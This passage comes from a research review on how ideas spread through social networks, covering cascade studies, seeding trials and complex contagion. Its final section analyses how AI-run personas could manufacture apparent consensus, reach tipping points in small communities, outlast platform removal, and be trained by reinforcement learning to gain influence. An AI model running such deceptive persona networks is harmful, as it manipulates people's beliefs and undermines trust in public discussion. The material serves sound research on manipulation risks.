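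Bakshy and colleagues then tried to predict which users would start large cascades. They used a statistical model that sorts users into groups based on their records from the first month, and compared its predictions with the second month. The records included how many accounts each user followed, how often they tweeted and when they joined, but only the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before improved the predictions. The model predicted the largest cascades, about 8.7 reposts per link in total, for users who had more than about 1,870 followers and had averaged 6.2 reposts per link from them.

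The predictions explained 98% of the variation in group averages but only 34% of the variation among individual users. Large cascades were so rare that even most people with many followers and a good record didn't produce them. A marketer could therefore be fairly confident about what a thousand such users would achieve together, but not about any one of them.

Adding ratings of the links' content to the model didn't improve its predictions. The researchers paid people to rate a sample of links, of which 795 were usable, for qualities such as how interesting they were and how good they made the rater feel. Links with higher ratings spread further on average, but many interesting links also failed to spread, which is probably why the ratings didn't help.

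Bakshy and colleagues also worked out whom a marketer should pay, assuming a price of one cent per follower for each sponsored post plus a fixed cost for finding and recruiting each person. If recruiting costs nothing, the least influential users, who have about 14 followers on average, are the best value, with more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential group. Fairly ordinary users are still the best value when recruiting costs $100 per person. At about $1,000, paying a few highly influential users makes more sense because recruiting many people becomes too expensive. These calculations depend on a guess about prices, so the pattern is more useful than the exact figures.

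The study's estimates of influence are probably too high, because like-minded users may post the same link independently. But the Twitter data would miss anyone who read a link and believed it without reposting it. Bakshy and colleagues also say that reposting need not imply any effect on purchases or political opinions, and they describe their conclusions as hypotheses for experiments to test.

### A few extra seeds

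If it's hard to tell who will start a large cascade, a planner can start with more people instead. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, asked how many more people, chosen at random, a planner would need to start with to match the spread from the best possible choices.

Their main model is the independent cascade, which suits news better than costly decisions. Hearing the news once is enough for someone to start passing it on. They get one chance to tell each contact who hasn't heard it, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability. The cascade ends when no one has any contacts left to try.

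Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi's 2018 draft of the paper illustrates the result with a star-shaped network, whose only ties connect one hub to everyone else. Suppose the hub has 1,000 contacts and each attempt to pass on the news succeeds half the time. If the hub is the seed, about 500 people hear the news. If the seed is a random contact, the hub hears it only half the time, so the average falls to about 250. With five random seeds, the chance that none of them reaches the hub is 1 in 32, and the average rises to about 484. A planner who doesn't know who the hub is can therefore reach about 97% as many people as by seeding the hub, using four additional seeds.

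This works because the more contacts a hub has, the more likely a random seed is to be one of them, so the news tends to reach the hub without the planner's help.

One way to model how news spreads is to decide at random, in advance, whether a conversation across each tie would succeed, and then delete the ties where it would fail. Everyone who still has a path to a seed will hear the news. If people have *d* ties on average and each conversation succeeds with probability *c*, the average person has *cd* working ties. When *cd* is greater than 1, these ties join a large share of the population into one cluster, and a single seed anywhere in it informs all of it. In a random network with *cd* = 1.5, the cluster contains about 58% of people. One random seed misses it 42% of the time, three all miss it about 7% of the time, and seven almost never all miss it.

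When *cd* is 1 or less, there is no giant cluster. Random seeding may then do much worse than the best seeding, but even the best seeding reaches only a tiny share of a large population. The published version of the result is therefore that either a few more random seeds can beat the best seeds, or the best seeds don't achieve much. This suggests that word of mouth is probably the wrong method for a planner who badly needs a network map to spread news.

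Akbarpour and colleagues proved this by comparing random seeding with a hypothetical planner who knows in advance which conversations will succeed. In a simulated network of 1,000 people with *cd* = 1.5, seven random seeds came within 5% of what this planner achieved with five. The result also held in simulations on real networks. In part of Facebook with nearly 4,000 users, where each attempt succeeded 5% of the time, ten random seeds did better than eleven that the researchers chose for their central position. Mapping a network can also be expensive. The draft cites an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take more than eight months.

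The result holds only when the number of seeds is small compared with the population. Random seeding also does worse when ideas must spread quickly: in simulations on Indian village networks, it needed up to about 15 extra seeds to match well-placed ones when only the first round or two of conversation counted, but fewer than nine when it had three rounds or more. And the result generally fails when people adopt only after several of their contacts have, because random seeds are unlikely to share a contact. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, found this problem in 200 villages in Malawi, where choosing central farmers was important for spreading a new farming technology because many farmers needed to learn from more than one person.

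### The Honduran village trials

Two large field trials in Honduras tested a cheap way to find well-connected people without mapping the social network. It relies on the friendship paradox, which is that a person's friends have, on average, more friends than the person does. This happens because someone with thirty friends appears on thirty people's lists of friends, while someone with one friend appears on only one. Researchers can therefore pick people at random, ask each to name their friends, and recruit one of those friends.

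For *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) ran an experiment in 32 isolated villages with 5,773 participants. They introduced two health products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, by giving them to 5% of the people in a village. For each product, they randomly assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing those people: at random, by picking friends of random villagers, or by picking the villagers whom others had named most often. The remaining five villages didn't receive that product. Each person chosen got the product, some instruction and four tickets to give to people outside their household, who could exchange them for the same product at a local shop. Anyone who did so received four more tickets to pass on.

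Villagers redeemed 74.3% of the available vitamin tickets where the seeds were friends of randomly chosen people, 66.2% where the seeds were chosen at random, and 61.0% where they were the most popular people. Kim and colleagues suggest that popular people tend to be friends with each other, so choosing them concentrates the seeds in one part of the village.

For chlorine, the method made little difference, and redemption was between 54.5% and 55.9% in all three groups. Vitamins were easy to take and villagers already thought well of them, but they used chlorine for washing clothes, and purifying water with it took several steps. Kim and colleagues think villagers may have needed encouragement from several people to adopt chlorine, which is called complex contagion.

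The vitamin result is promising but less certain than it looks. The main comparison treated thousands of tickets as separate observations, although the researchers had randomised villages, with only nine per method. A second analysis allowed for differences between villages and still found that people redeemed the first round of tickets faster where the seeds were friends. In the second round, which is closer to a real cascade, the advantage was small and could have been due to chance. The trial measured whether people collected the vitamins and asked whether they took them, but nobody checked in their homes.

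*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes a much larger test, with 24,702 people in 176 villages. Christakis had also worked on the earlier trial. Health workers visited selected households every month for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, newborn care and related topics. The researchers set the share of households selected in each village at one of eight levels, from none to all, and chose the households either at random or by picking friends of randomly chosen people. Two years after the first survey, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among everyone, including people the health workers had never visited.

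The researchers mainly wanted to know how many households they had to visit to change a village as much as visiting all of them would. For 34 of the 117 outcomes, choosing friends was more efficient than choosing at random and reduced the share of households that needed visits by 7.4% on average. For example, in spreading the belief that a father should go with the mother to prenatal appointments, visiting 32% of households through the friend method worked as well as visiting 39% at random, and both came close to the effect of visiting everyone.

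Not every selected household got the full programme. When Airoldi and Christakis counted only households that had at least 15 of the 22 visits, the friend method was more efficient for 93 outcomes, but the average saving fell to 2.89%. The method therefore seems to help with many outcomes, but usually only a little. The visits had a detectable effect on the people who received them for only 33 of the 117 outcomes, and it's unclear what it means for seeds to spread something they hadn't learned. Among those 33, the friend method was more efficient for 12, with an average saving of 12.3%.

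The friend method tended to help more with things that were easier to learn or adopt. Effects also reached friends of friends of the households that received visits. This is good evidence that ideas can spread beyond a seed's own contacts, but not that they spread across a whole region.

These findings are more compatible with Akbarpour and colleagues' result than they first appear. In the prenatal example, a planner who knows nothing about friendships could match the friend method by choosing households at random and visiting about a fifth more of them. Asking for names is worth doing if it is cheap. Otherwise, adding households is a reasonable substitute, though 22 months of visits make each extra household much more expensive than telling one more person some news.

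The friend method hasn't worked everywhere. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), a review, describes a study of student drinking in which recruiting the most central students reduced drinking more than recruiting random ones, while three friend-based strategies brought no significant improvement. That is almost the reverse of the vitamin result. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) suggests a compromise in which recruiters start from random people and then recruit their best-connected contacts. In threshold simulations on ten real networks of 100 to 7,600 people, this beat other strategies that needed similarly little information. It worked best where some people had far more ties than others.

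### From villages to platforms

The Honduran trials are stronger evidence about cause and effect than the Twitter study, because the researchers chose the seeds. But village networks are much smaller than Twitter's. In the larger trial, villages had between 41 and 509 adolescents and adults, and households had 7.7 close ties on average and 43 at most. In the Twitter data, the median user had 85 followers and the most popular had nearly four million. The trials could compare villagers with more and fewer friends, but they couldn't test anyone with an audience that large.

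The ties between villagers also differ from online follows, which are usually single, one-way ties. Airoldi and Christakis counted two people as connected if either named the other as a close friend, someone they spent free time with or someone they confided in. Two villagers may also be friends, relatives and neighbours at once. *Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks* (2025), a follow-up in 110 of the same villages, examines how different kinds of relationship combine to carry health knowledge and practices.

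Some of the findings probably carry over to online networks. The friendship paradox has an online counterpart, since the accounts that random users follow tend to have more followers than random users do. *Friendship paradoxes in networks* describes a test by Ben Sliman and Kohli on a network of one-way ties, whose results implied that seeding the accounts people follow would reach more users than seeding random accounts or their followers. This is evidence about reach, though, and the vitamin trial suggests that the people with the most ties don't always get the most others to act.

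The advantage of using many ordinary seeds also appears in Akbarpour and colleagues' Facebook simulations and in the Twitter data. The evidence for it is strongest for things that people will pass on after hearing them once, such as links and news. The villages provide evidence that seeds can change practices as well as knowledge, but those seeds were real neighbours whom health workers had visited for almost two years. No trial covered here tested whether a stranger's account could do the same.

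## When do people need to hear an idea from several sources?

People need to hear news only once, but they seem to have needed more than that to adopt chlorine in Honduras and the new farming technique in Malawi. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives the best-known account of this difference. It distinguishes simple contagions, such as a cold or a football score, which can spread through contact with a single source, from complex contagions, which require contact with two or more.

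The number of sources matters here, not the number of exposures. A friend who recommends a diet five times is one source, while five friends who each mention it once are five. In a simple contagion, though, it makes no difference who is talking. If each exposure has an independent 10% chance of working, five exposures from the same person have a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵), the same as one each from five people.

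Centola and Macy suggest four reasons why people might wait for several sources. Some actions, such as striking, are more worthwhile when others have already joined. A strange story is more credible from several people because it is less likely to be made up. A new fashion is less embarrassing once friends are wearing it. And at gatherings such as protests, people stir up each other's emotions.

People who haven't adopted something can also make others less likely to adopt it. Centola and Macy think someone may believe an urban legend after hearing it from a certain number of people, however many others never mention it. But someone deciding whether to stop littering will also notice the neighbours who still litter.

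*Complex contagions*, a later handbook chapter by Centola, describes an example from Facebook. In March 2013, while the US Supreme Court was hearing two cases on same-sex marriage, a campaign group asked users to change their profile picture to a red and pink equals sign. Nearly three million people did so within a week. The Facebook researchers Bogdan State and Lada Adamic found that popular photos usually spread after a single contact, whereas most people changed their profile picture only after several friends had. Both actions take a few clicks, so the difference probably lay in the risk of a quarrel with friends who disagreed. But the data were observational, and supporters of same-sex marriage may have had many friends who supported it too.

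### Long ties and wide bridges

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances are better than close friends at spreading things widely, because close friends tend to know each other and hear the same news, while an acquaintance often belongs to a different circle. Network researchers call a tie between otherwise distant people a long tie. A few long ties are enough for news or disease to cross a large population quickly.

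Centola and Macy argue that this fails for complex contagions. Imagine a hundred households around a lake, each of which knows the two nearest households on either side. Households 1 and 2 install solar panels, and every other household will install them once two households it knows have done so. Household 3 knows both, so it installs panels. Household 4 knows 2 and 3, so it installs them next, and the panels spread around the lake.

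Now suppose household 1 loses touch with household 3 and befriends household 50, on the far shore. News would reach the far shore at once, but the panels would not, because household 50 knows only one household that has them. Household 3 now also knows only one household with panels, so they stop spreading on that side. They can still spread in the other direction, but one more missing tie there could stop them.

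The panels can spread across the lake if three ties connect the two shores. Two ties persuade one household on the far shore, and the third helps persuade its neighbour. Centola and Macy call the number of ties between two neighbourhoods the width of the bridge. If each person adopts only after *a* contacts have, the bridge needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties, or three when *a* is 2 and ten when it is 4. Clusters of friends who know each other provide bridges this wide, but long ties scattered at random rarely do.

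Researchers simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours, and replaced some of the local ties with random ones. When people adopted an idea only after two of their contacts had, a few random ties made no difference and a moderate number sped up the spread. Once more than roughly one tie in ten was random, cascades went from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

In one version of their model, Centola and Macy made 5,000 of the 40,000 people opinion leaders, with enough influence to persuade all their contacts alone. Wide bridges were still necessary, because the people whom these leaders persuaded then had to persuade others. The test was rather hard on leaders, though, because Centola and Macy kept average influence constant by making everyone else less persuasive. Networks with a few large hubs did worse still, because a hub is only one source for each of its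 contacts, however many ties it has. In those networks, spread largely failed once one tie in a thousand was random.

### What a little chance adoption changes

In Centola and Macy's main model, nobody adopts below their threshold. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, reply that real people are less strict. In the studies they examined, many people adopted after only one contact had, which a strict threshold of two would rule out, and each further contact multiplied the adoption rate by less than five.

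They therefore let people with one adopting contact adopt occasionally, while people with two always did. They compared a 1,000-person ring, like the one around the lake, with a version in which random long ties replaced half of the local ones. Adoption spread faster in the version with long ties as long as the chance of adopting after one contact was above about 0.7% per round.

Such a small chance is enough because it keeps the idea spreading along the ring past the missing ties. As the group of adopters grows, more long ties lead out of it, until two of them reach the same distant person. That person then has two sources, and the idea has crossed the ring. This becomes likely once the group reaches roughly the square root of the population, or around 100 people in a town of 10,000. The required chance therefore shrinks as the population grows.

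Eckles and colleagues also ran simulations on real networks from Chinese, Indian and Ugandan villages and from Facebook at US colleges. When people had a 5% chance of adopting after contact with one adopter, replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones shortened the time to 90% adoption in all four sets of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up adoption more than adding 25% more ties between people who already had a contact in common.

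Centola and Macy also added chance, but found that long ties still hindered spread. The difference may be that people in their model could drop the behaviour, whereas adopters in Eckles and colleagues' model never did. If so, long ties should do more to spread solar panels, which people rarely remove, than a diet that people abandon when nobody around them keeps to it. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, treat the question as one of degree, with long ties supplying reach and clusters supplying reinforcement.

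### The second friend

In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) used a nationwide mobile phone marketing campaign to test experimentally whether a second source adds more than the first. They mapped a network of 48 million people from three months of calls and texts, then encouraged randomly chosen customers to share a coupon for mobile data. Some people had one encouraged friend and others had two. The main analysis covers about 2.5 million people.

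Only about one in nine of the encouraged friends redeemed the coupon. Lee and colleagues used the random assignment to estimate the effect of those who did. Having one friend who had redeemed the coupon raised a person's chance of doing so within a week by 1.0 percentage point, and having two raised it by 6.0 points. If the friends' effects had been independent, two would have raised it by about 2 points. The second friend instead added about 5 points, five times as much as the first. The estimate for two friends is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 3.6 to 8.4 points, but the whole range is well above 2 points.

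Friends who shared more contacts with the person also had more influence, which fits the argument for clustered ties. However, the data covered friends who phoned or texted each other, and a coupon for mobile data is very different from a political opinion.

The campaign also produced accidental evidence to the contrary. A few customers posted their coupon codes in an online community, and people redeemed four of those codes 10 to 50 times as often as the others. Lee and colleagues removed these codes from the analysis. The strangers' posts evidently reached plenty of people who were willing to redeem a free coupon without a friend's example, although nobody knows how many saw the posts and did nothing.

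Lee and colleagues also show why complex contagion is hard to detect from overall growth in adoption. In their simulations, adoption usually grew at the exponential rate of a simple contagion even when people responded more strongly to a second source. While an idea is rare, hardly anyone has two contacts who have adopted it, so reinforcement seldom occurs. Even when a post seems to "go viral", many of the people who take it up may therefore have needed to see it from several sources. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2025) examines the possibility that people follow different rules for adopting the same idea.

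### Two farmers in each village

Beaman and colleagues tested what this implies for choosing whom to teach first. Malawi's Ministry of Agriculture wanted farmers to try pit planting, a little-known technique that had raised yields by 40–100% in controlled tests. Government advisers trained two farmers in each of 200 villages and asked them to tell others about it.

If one adopting contact is enough to persuade a farmer, the two seeds should be far apart so that they reach different people. If farmers need two, the seeds should be close together, with contacts in common. The researchers mapped who learned about farming from whom. They then used simulations to choose the best pair under the first assumption in 50 villages and under the second in another 50. In a third group of 50, they also placed the seeds close together, but judged closeness by where people lived. In the last 50, the advisers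 chose the seeds.

Beaman and colleagues explain why a sensible farmer might wait to hear from a second neighbour before trying a technique. Suppose she starts out 50% sure that it is profitable, each neighbour's report is right 60% of the time, and trying it is worthwhile only if she is at least 65% sure. One favourable report makes her 60% sure, so she does nothing. Two make her 69% sure, because 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) is about 0.69, so she tries it.

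That calculation treats the two reports as independent. The researchers assume that farmers don't work out whether both neighbours learned from the same person, and they cite laboratory evidence from India to support this. Synthetic consensus also relies on people treating reports from a common source as independent.

After three years, in 45% of the villages where the advisers chose which farmers to train, no one else had taken up pit planting. Where the researchers chose the farmers on the assumption that people need two sources, the likelihood of at least one other person adopting was 56% higher. Adoption in those villages rose from nothing to about 11%. It was three percentage points lower in the advisers' villages in both the second and third years, but only the second-year difference was statistically significant. The choice of farmers clearly affected whether pit planting spread at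 all and had a modest effect on how widely it spread. The advisers were a demanding comparison because they could pick farmers they knew to be keen or trusted.

### Bots as sources

*Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest controlled test of whether artificial accounts can serve as several sources. Between 15 November and 2 December 2014, 39 automated accounts that looked human at a glance spread eight harmless new hashtags on Twitter. The accounts had about 25,000 followers in total, mainly in the San Francisco area. One hashtag encouraged flu shots, another was for pictures of celebrities' faces on turkeys, and a third spread a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in town.

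Many people followed more than one bot, and the bots retweeted each other, so some users received a hashtag from several accounts and others from only one. The researchers logged how many tweets each bot had sent to a user before that user retweeted anything. They couldn't tell which tweets people had seen, so they assumed that each tweet was equally likely to be seen and repeated the analysis for a wide range of probabilities.

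They then compared two explanations of who retweeted. In the first, the chance of retweeting depended only on the total number of tweets a person had seen. In the second, it depended on how many different bots the tweets came from, and rose faster near a threshold. The second fitted the data better at every chance of seeing a tweet that they assumed, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. The first predicted too few retweets from people with few exposures and too many from people with many.

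This is reasonable evidence that people treated the bots as separate sources when deciding whether to retweet. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how many bots each person followed, and people who follow several unfamiliar accounts may also retweet more readily. Hodas and Lerman (2014) found in *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion* that a post's position on the screen strongly affects whether people respond to it, and that responses to repeated exposure on Twitter and Digg look much simpler after accounting for this. Assuming an equal chance of seeing every tweet ignores these differences in visibility.

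The experiment can't show that the bots changed anyone's opinion, because nobody asked the followers what they thought before or after. Someone can retweet a joke about turkeys, or a rumour about Banksy, without believing anything new. None of the hashtags required people to give up a view they already held, and no one was campaigning against them. Even for the flu shot message, the researchers counted retweets, not vaccinations. A bot that posts hashtags for a few weeks also has little chance to build the trust that opinion leaders have.

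Emilio Ferrara, one of the researchers, said in a university article (USC Viterbi, 2017) that several decentralised bots sharing the same content would work better than a single account with many followers. He gave the example of a health crisis, where the bots could reach people who don't follow the official agency. He may be right, but the experiment didn't compare the bots with a large single account.

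### When ties concentrate on a few hubs

A hub can reach a thousand people and still be only one source for each of them, which is a weakness in a seed if people need several sources. Hsiao and Christakis argue that targeting hubs therefore works less well when a network's ties are more concentrated on a few hubs, especially when thresholds are high.

The first simulation had 100 people with an average of seven ties each, and the ten best-connected people were the seeds. Each other person adopted once at least 15% of their contacts had. When ties were spread at random, everyone ended up adopting. When the same number of ties was heavily concentrated on a few people, adoption stopped at slightly over half. The difference between the two networks was much smaller when the seeds were chosen at random.

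In the simulations, the idea didn't spread at all when the threshold was 30% or higher. At lower thresholds, more concentration meant less adoption, and the loss grew with the threshold. According to the regression that Hsiao and Christakis fitted to the simulations, concentration also reduced the advantage of choosing hubs over random people when the threshold was above about 12%, but increased it below that. With seven contacts, one adopter is about 14% of them, so this change happens close to the point at which an average person begins to need a second source.

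The simulations suggest that heavy concentration leaves the people around a hub with few ties to each other and hubs with fewer ties to other hubs. The idea then reaches many people at the edge of the network but stalls there for lack of reinforcement. Kim and colleagues suggested nearly the opposite, that popular seeds did poorly in the first Honduran trial because they were friends with each other.

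Hsiao and Christakis then reanalyzed the data from that trial. Among the nine villages where the most popular people had received chlorine, villagers redeemed fewer tickets in those with more concentrated ties. Among the nine where popular people had received vitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, mostly because of a single village. The chlorine result held when they accounted for village size and for how much popular people tended to be friends with each other.

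The pattern matches what Hsiao and Christakis predicted, but nine villages per product is very few, and villages with concentrated ties may differ in other ways. Nobody measured the villagers' thresholds. Hsiao and Christakis treat chlorine as the high-threshold product partly because fewer people took it up, but people may have turned it down because they didn't want it, regardless of how many neighbours used it. The simulations avoid these problems but, like Watts and Dodds's model, they count every contact equally.

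## What does diffusion research predict for AI-run personas?

The bots in the 2014 Twitter experiment spread hashtags that researchers had chosen for them. An AI-run persona can also write its own posts, answer replies and adjust to what people respond to, and one operator could run many of them. Research on how ideas spread among people supports five predictions about such personas. Some are model results, which come from a simulation or a formal model. The others are inferences, which apply findings about people to personas and may fail where the two differ.

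1. Most AI-run personas will reach few people. (Inference)
2. For contested beliefs, many modest accounts that seem independent will do more than one hub. For simple news, a hub will do more. (Model result)
3. The audience's readiness will matter more than who starts. (Model result)
4. Leadership takes time to build, so the rate at which platforms remove personas will limit how many become leaders. (Inference)
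5. Winning over a real opinion leader will cost less than creating an artificial one. (Inference)

### Reach

People rarely reposted links in the Twitter data that Bakshy and colleagues collected, even though most users in it already had followers. A new persona has none, so a typical persona's links should be reposted even less often than a typical person's.

But an operator who runs many personas needs only one to succeed. If one post in a thousand spreads widely, a thousand posts have a 63% chance of producing at least one that does (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and AI makes a thousand posts easy to produce. Journalists would probably write about the persona behind that post and not the rest.

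### One large account or many small ones

An operator could run one persona with 10,000 followers or 100 personas with 100 followers each. If nobody follows more than one of the small personas, together they also reach 10,000 people once each and have no advantage over the large one. If each follower follows five of them, they reach only 2,000 people, but each person hears from five accounts. Small accounts therefore help with contested beliefs, where people need several sources, only if their audiences overlap, and that overlap reduces their reach.

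People need to hear news only once, so reaching the large account's 10,000 followers is more useful than reaching the 2,000. The large account's advantage should be modest when people pass the news on, because Akbarpour and colleagues found that starting with a few extra ordinary people can spread information nearly as far as starting with a hub.

The small accounts also have to seem independent. Suppose a reader, like the farmer considering pit planting, starts out 50% sure and thinks that any one report is right 60% of the time. If five accounts agree and she treats them as separate witnesses, the same calculation makes her 88% sure. If she knows that one operator wrote all five posts, she should count them as one report at most, which would make her at most 60% sure. If she thinks the operator would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true, she should stay at 50%. Synthetic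 consensus should therefore stop persuading people once they suspect a common source.

*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulates how fake accounts affect the content people see. The model adds about 500 fake accounts to a network of 10,006 real Twitter accounts, which follow about 180 others on average. Each simulated user has a feed of 15 recent messages. On each turn, a user either posts something new or reshares a message from the feed, favouring messages that are appealing, recent and popular. The fake accounts post only worthless content. The study compares the average quality of real users' feeds with and without the fake accounts.

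Fake accounts did the most damage by gaining followers. When each real user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half. When the chance was 1%, making all the fake content as appealing as possible reduced quality to about 70%, and sharing it 64 times over to make it look popular had a similar effect. Fake accounts that sought out users with many followers did less damage than those with random followers. Their worthless messages crowded each other out in the popular users' feeds, and most other users saw few of them.

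This difference appeared only when the fake accounts had many followers. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), an early version of the same work, found that targeting hubs was slightly more harmful than random targeting when each real user had less than about a 1% chance of following each fake account, and less harmful when the chance was higher. So hubs may matter a little to a small operation and hardly at all to a large one.

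A 10% chance of following each fake account is a strong assumption. With 500 fake accounts, the average user would follow about 50 of them, more than a fifth of the accounts they follow. The simulation starts with those followers in place, so it can't show how hard it would be to win them. It also leaves out the posts that platforms recommend from accounts a user doesn't follow, which might help personas with few followers.

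Truong and colleagues treat sharing as a simple contagion, and they note that they measured the quality of content, not whether fake accounts could persuade people of an opinion. Their result therefore supports reaching many users over targeting influential ones, but only for exposure. The case for using many small accounts to spread contested beliefs still rests on threshold models, such as Centola and Macy's, which were not designed with fake accounts in mind.

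### Committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested how many determined people it takes to change what a group does. The researchers divided 194 people recruited online into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members worked in random pairs, and both typed a name for the same picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own pair's answers and didn't know the group's size, yet every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a different name.

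In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, an average of only 6% of the other members used the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched to it. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The researchers explain the jump with a model in which people remember roughly their last 12 rounds and choose the name most likely to match their next partner's. The model's tipping point in large groups is 24.3%. Longer memories raise it, but it stays well below half. Earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%, and Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal value.

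An operator would need 134 personas to make up 25% of a forum with 400 real members, and more than three million to do the same on a platform with 10 million real users. Committed groups of personas are therefore a more realistic threat to small communities than to whole platforms.

Everyone in the experiment had about the same number of turns, but a persona can post all day. If people judge what is normal by counting posts, personas that post four times as often as everyone else would need to make up only one in 13 accounts. If people count separate sources, as research on complex contagion suggests, the extra posts would help much less.

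Naming a face also differs from holding a belief. Participants had no reason to prefer one name except that it matched a partner's, whereas people with a contested belief usually care whether it is true. When the researchers added a bias towards the established name to their model, the tipping point rose only slightly, but they didn't test this on people.

Contested beliefs have committed supporters on both sides. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* (2012) models two rival groups who never change their minds. Adding members to one group can suddenly tip the network only while the rival group is below a critical size. Above that size, new members bring gradual gains. The face-naming experiment is therefore better evidence about what people will say in a group than about what they will come to believe.

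### Readiness

In Watts and Dodds's simulations, large cascades depended on whether enough easily influenced people had ties to one another, and who went first mattered little. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* (2021) describes a similar pattern for committed minorities. In its simulations of 1,000 people, a new behaviour didn't spread within 50,000 steps when less than 19% of people were committed to it, and spread quickly when more than 25% were. Between those levels, the speed depended on the share of "explorers", who are readier than others to try the alternative.

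If this holds for personas, the same persona could fail in one community and succeed in another, and its operator would often have to try it to find out. Personas are cheap, so operators can afford to try them. Their main use might then be to find people who are already receptive, and they would mostly strengthen views that people were inclined to hold, as the media did in Erie County.

The prediction is hard to refute, because after an idea has spread, anyone can say that the audience must have been ready. A fair test would first measure how receptive several communities are, then introduce the same personas to all of them.

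### Time and removal

Personas need time to establish competence, trust and contacts, and platforms may remove them before they do. If a following takes 16 weeks to build and a platform removes a fixed share *r* of personas every week, whatever their age, the proportion that survives long enough is (1 − *r*)¹⁶. The 16 weeks and the rates in the table are illustrative rather than measured.

| Weekly removal rate | Personas that last 16 weeks | Personas started for each one that lasts | Total weeks of operation for each one that lasts |
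|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 2.3 | 25 |
| 10% | 19% | 5.4 | 44 |
| 20% | 3% | 36 | 173 |

Removing personas four times as fast leaves about one sixteenth as many survivors, and those survivors have less time to use their position. An established persona lasts another 20 weeks on average if 5% are removed each week, but only five weeks if 20% are.

Removal is unlikely to be this regular. Platforms may catch most personas in their first days, in which case those that get through are safer than the table implies. They may also find a whole network and remove every persona in it at once, however old. AI might also shorten the time it takes to build a following. If it took eight weeks, 66% of personas would last that long at a 5% weekly removal rate, and 17% at 20%.

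The calculation matters most for personas that need a history, as opinion leaders do. A few hundred new accounts could create a false impression of agreement within days without any history, so fast removal should limit artificial leaders more than artificial crowds.

### Recruiting a real leader

Real opinion leaders already have the trust and contacts that would take months to build for a persona, and Kelly's team prepared opinion leaders in a few sessions. A leader may not even need to be recruited, since getting them to repeat a claim once can be enough.

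There are good reasons to doubt this prediction. Aral and Walker found that influential people are harder to influence than others, and Rogers found that leaders can lose their standing when they come to resemble the people who recruited them. A real person can also refuse to be recruited and make the attempt public. And 173 weeks of operation may cost very little if software does nearly all the work.

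The prediction seems safest for opinion leaders in the original sense, because a persona can't have spent years as someone's neighbour. It is weaker for influencers, whose followers don't know them personally either.

### Simulations with AI agents

Models with fixed rules leave out what people write to each other. In newer simulations, a large language model (LLM) plays each user, reading posts and writing its own.

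In *Synthetic Social Media Influence Experimentation*, Jin and Guo (2024) trained an artificial opinion leader. Their simulated users wrote posts, formed opinions on a topic, and followed or unfollowed each other depending on how discussions went. The leader learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. It was rewarded for gaining influence and followers, and it adjusted its language to get more of both. It became a stable and consistent leader only when the researchers restricted the actions it could choose from and let it observe itself. The experiment shows that software can learn to lead other software, but the leader may have learned what appeals to an LLM, which could be quite different from what appeals to people.

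Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, studied where in a network a few manipulators polarise opinion most. They gave each agent an opinion between −1 and 1 and turned two, four or six agents into manipulators, who posted more and held extreme views. Choosing them from different communities increased polarisation more than choosing them at random or choosing the network's best-connected agents. Manipulators who never changed their minds had much more effect than those who could. Countermeasures such as adding neutral posts reduced the polarisation but generally didn't undo it.

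This experiment gives only limited support for spreading out, because the method favoured well-connected agents within each community, so the manipulators were local hubs. They were also existing members with an audience, so the experiment is closer to winning over real leaders than to creating personas. The manipulators pushed opinions further in the direction people were already leaning, which is easier than changing their minds.

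In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) put 48 agents in a network and had them judge medical statements over ten rounds, showing them a summary of their neighbours' views each time. Giving agents expert labels such as "clinical physician" made them change their answers more often but had no statistically significant effect on how far the group moved towards agreement. Agents that shared one model mostly agreed from the start, so the labels had little room to increase agreement. Using models with specialist training in fields such as medicine had a large effect. Some agents then became consistently more influential than others, but only slightly, as differences between agents explained just 3% to 6% of the variation.

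These results depend heavily on which language model runs the agents. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had agents debate whether a ship remains the same ship after every part has been replaced. Two models produced different patterns of opinion change in comparable networks, so they can't both show how people behave. Cau and colleagues also cite research in which LLM agents drift towards consensus, avoid intense conflict and favour scientifically accurate answers. All three tendencies would distort a simulation of a political argument.

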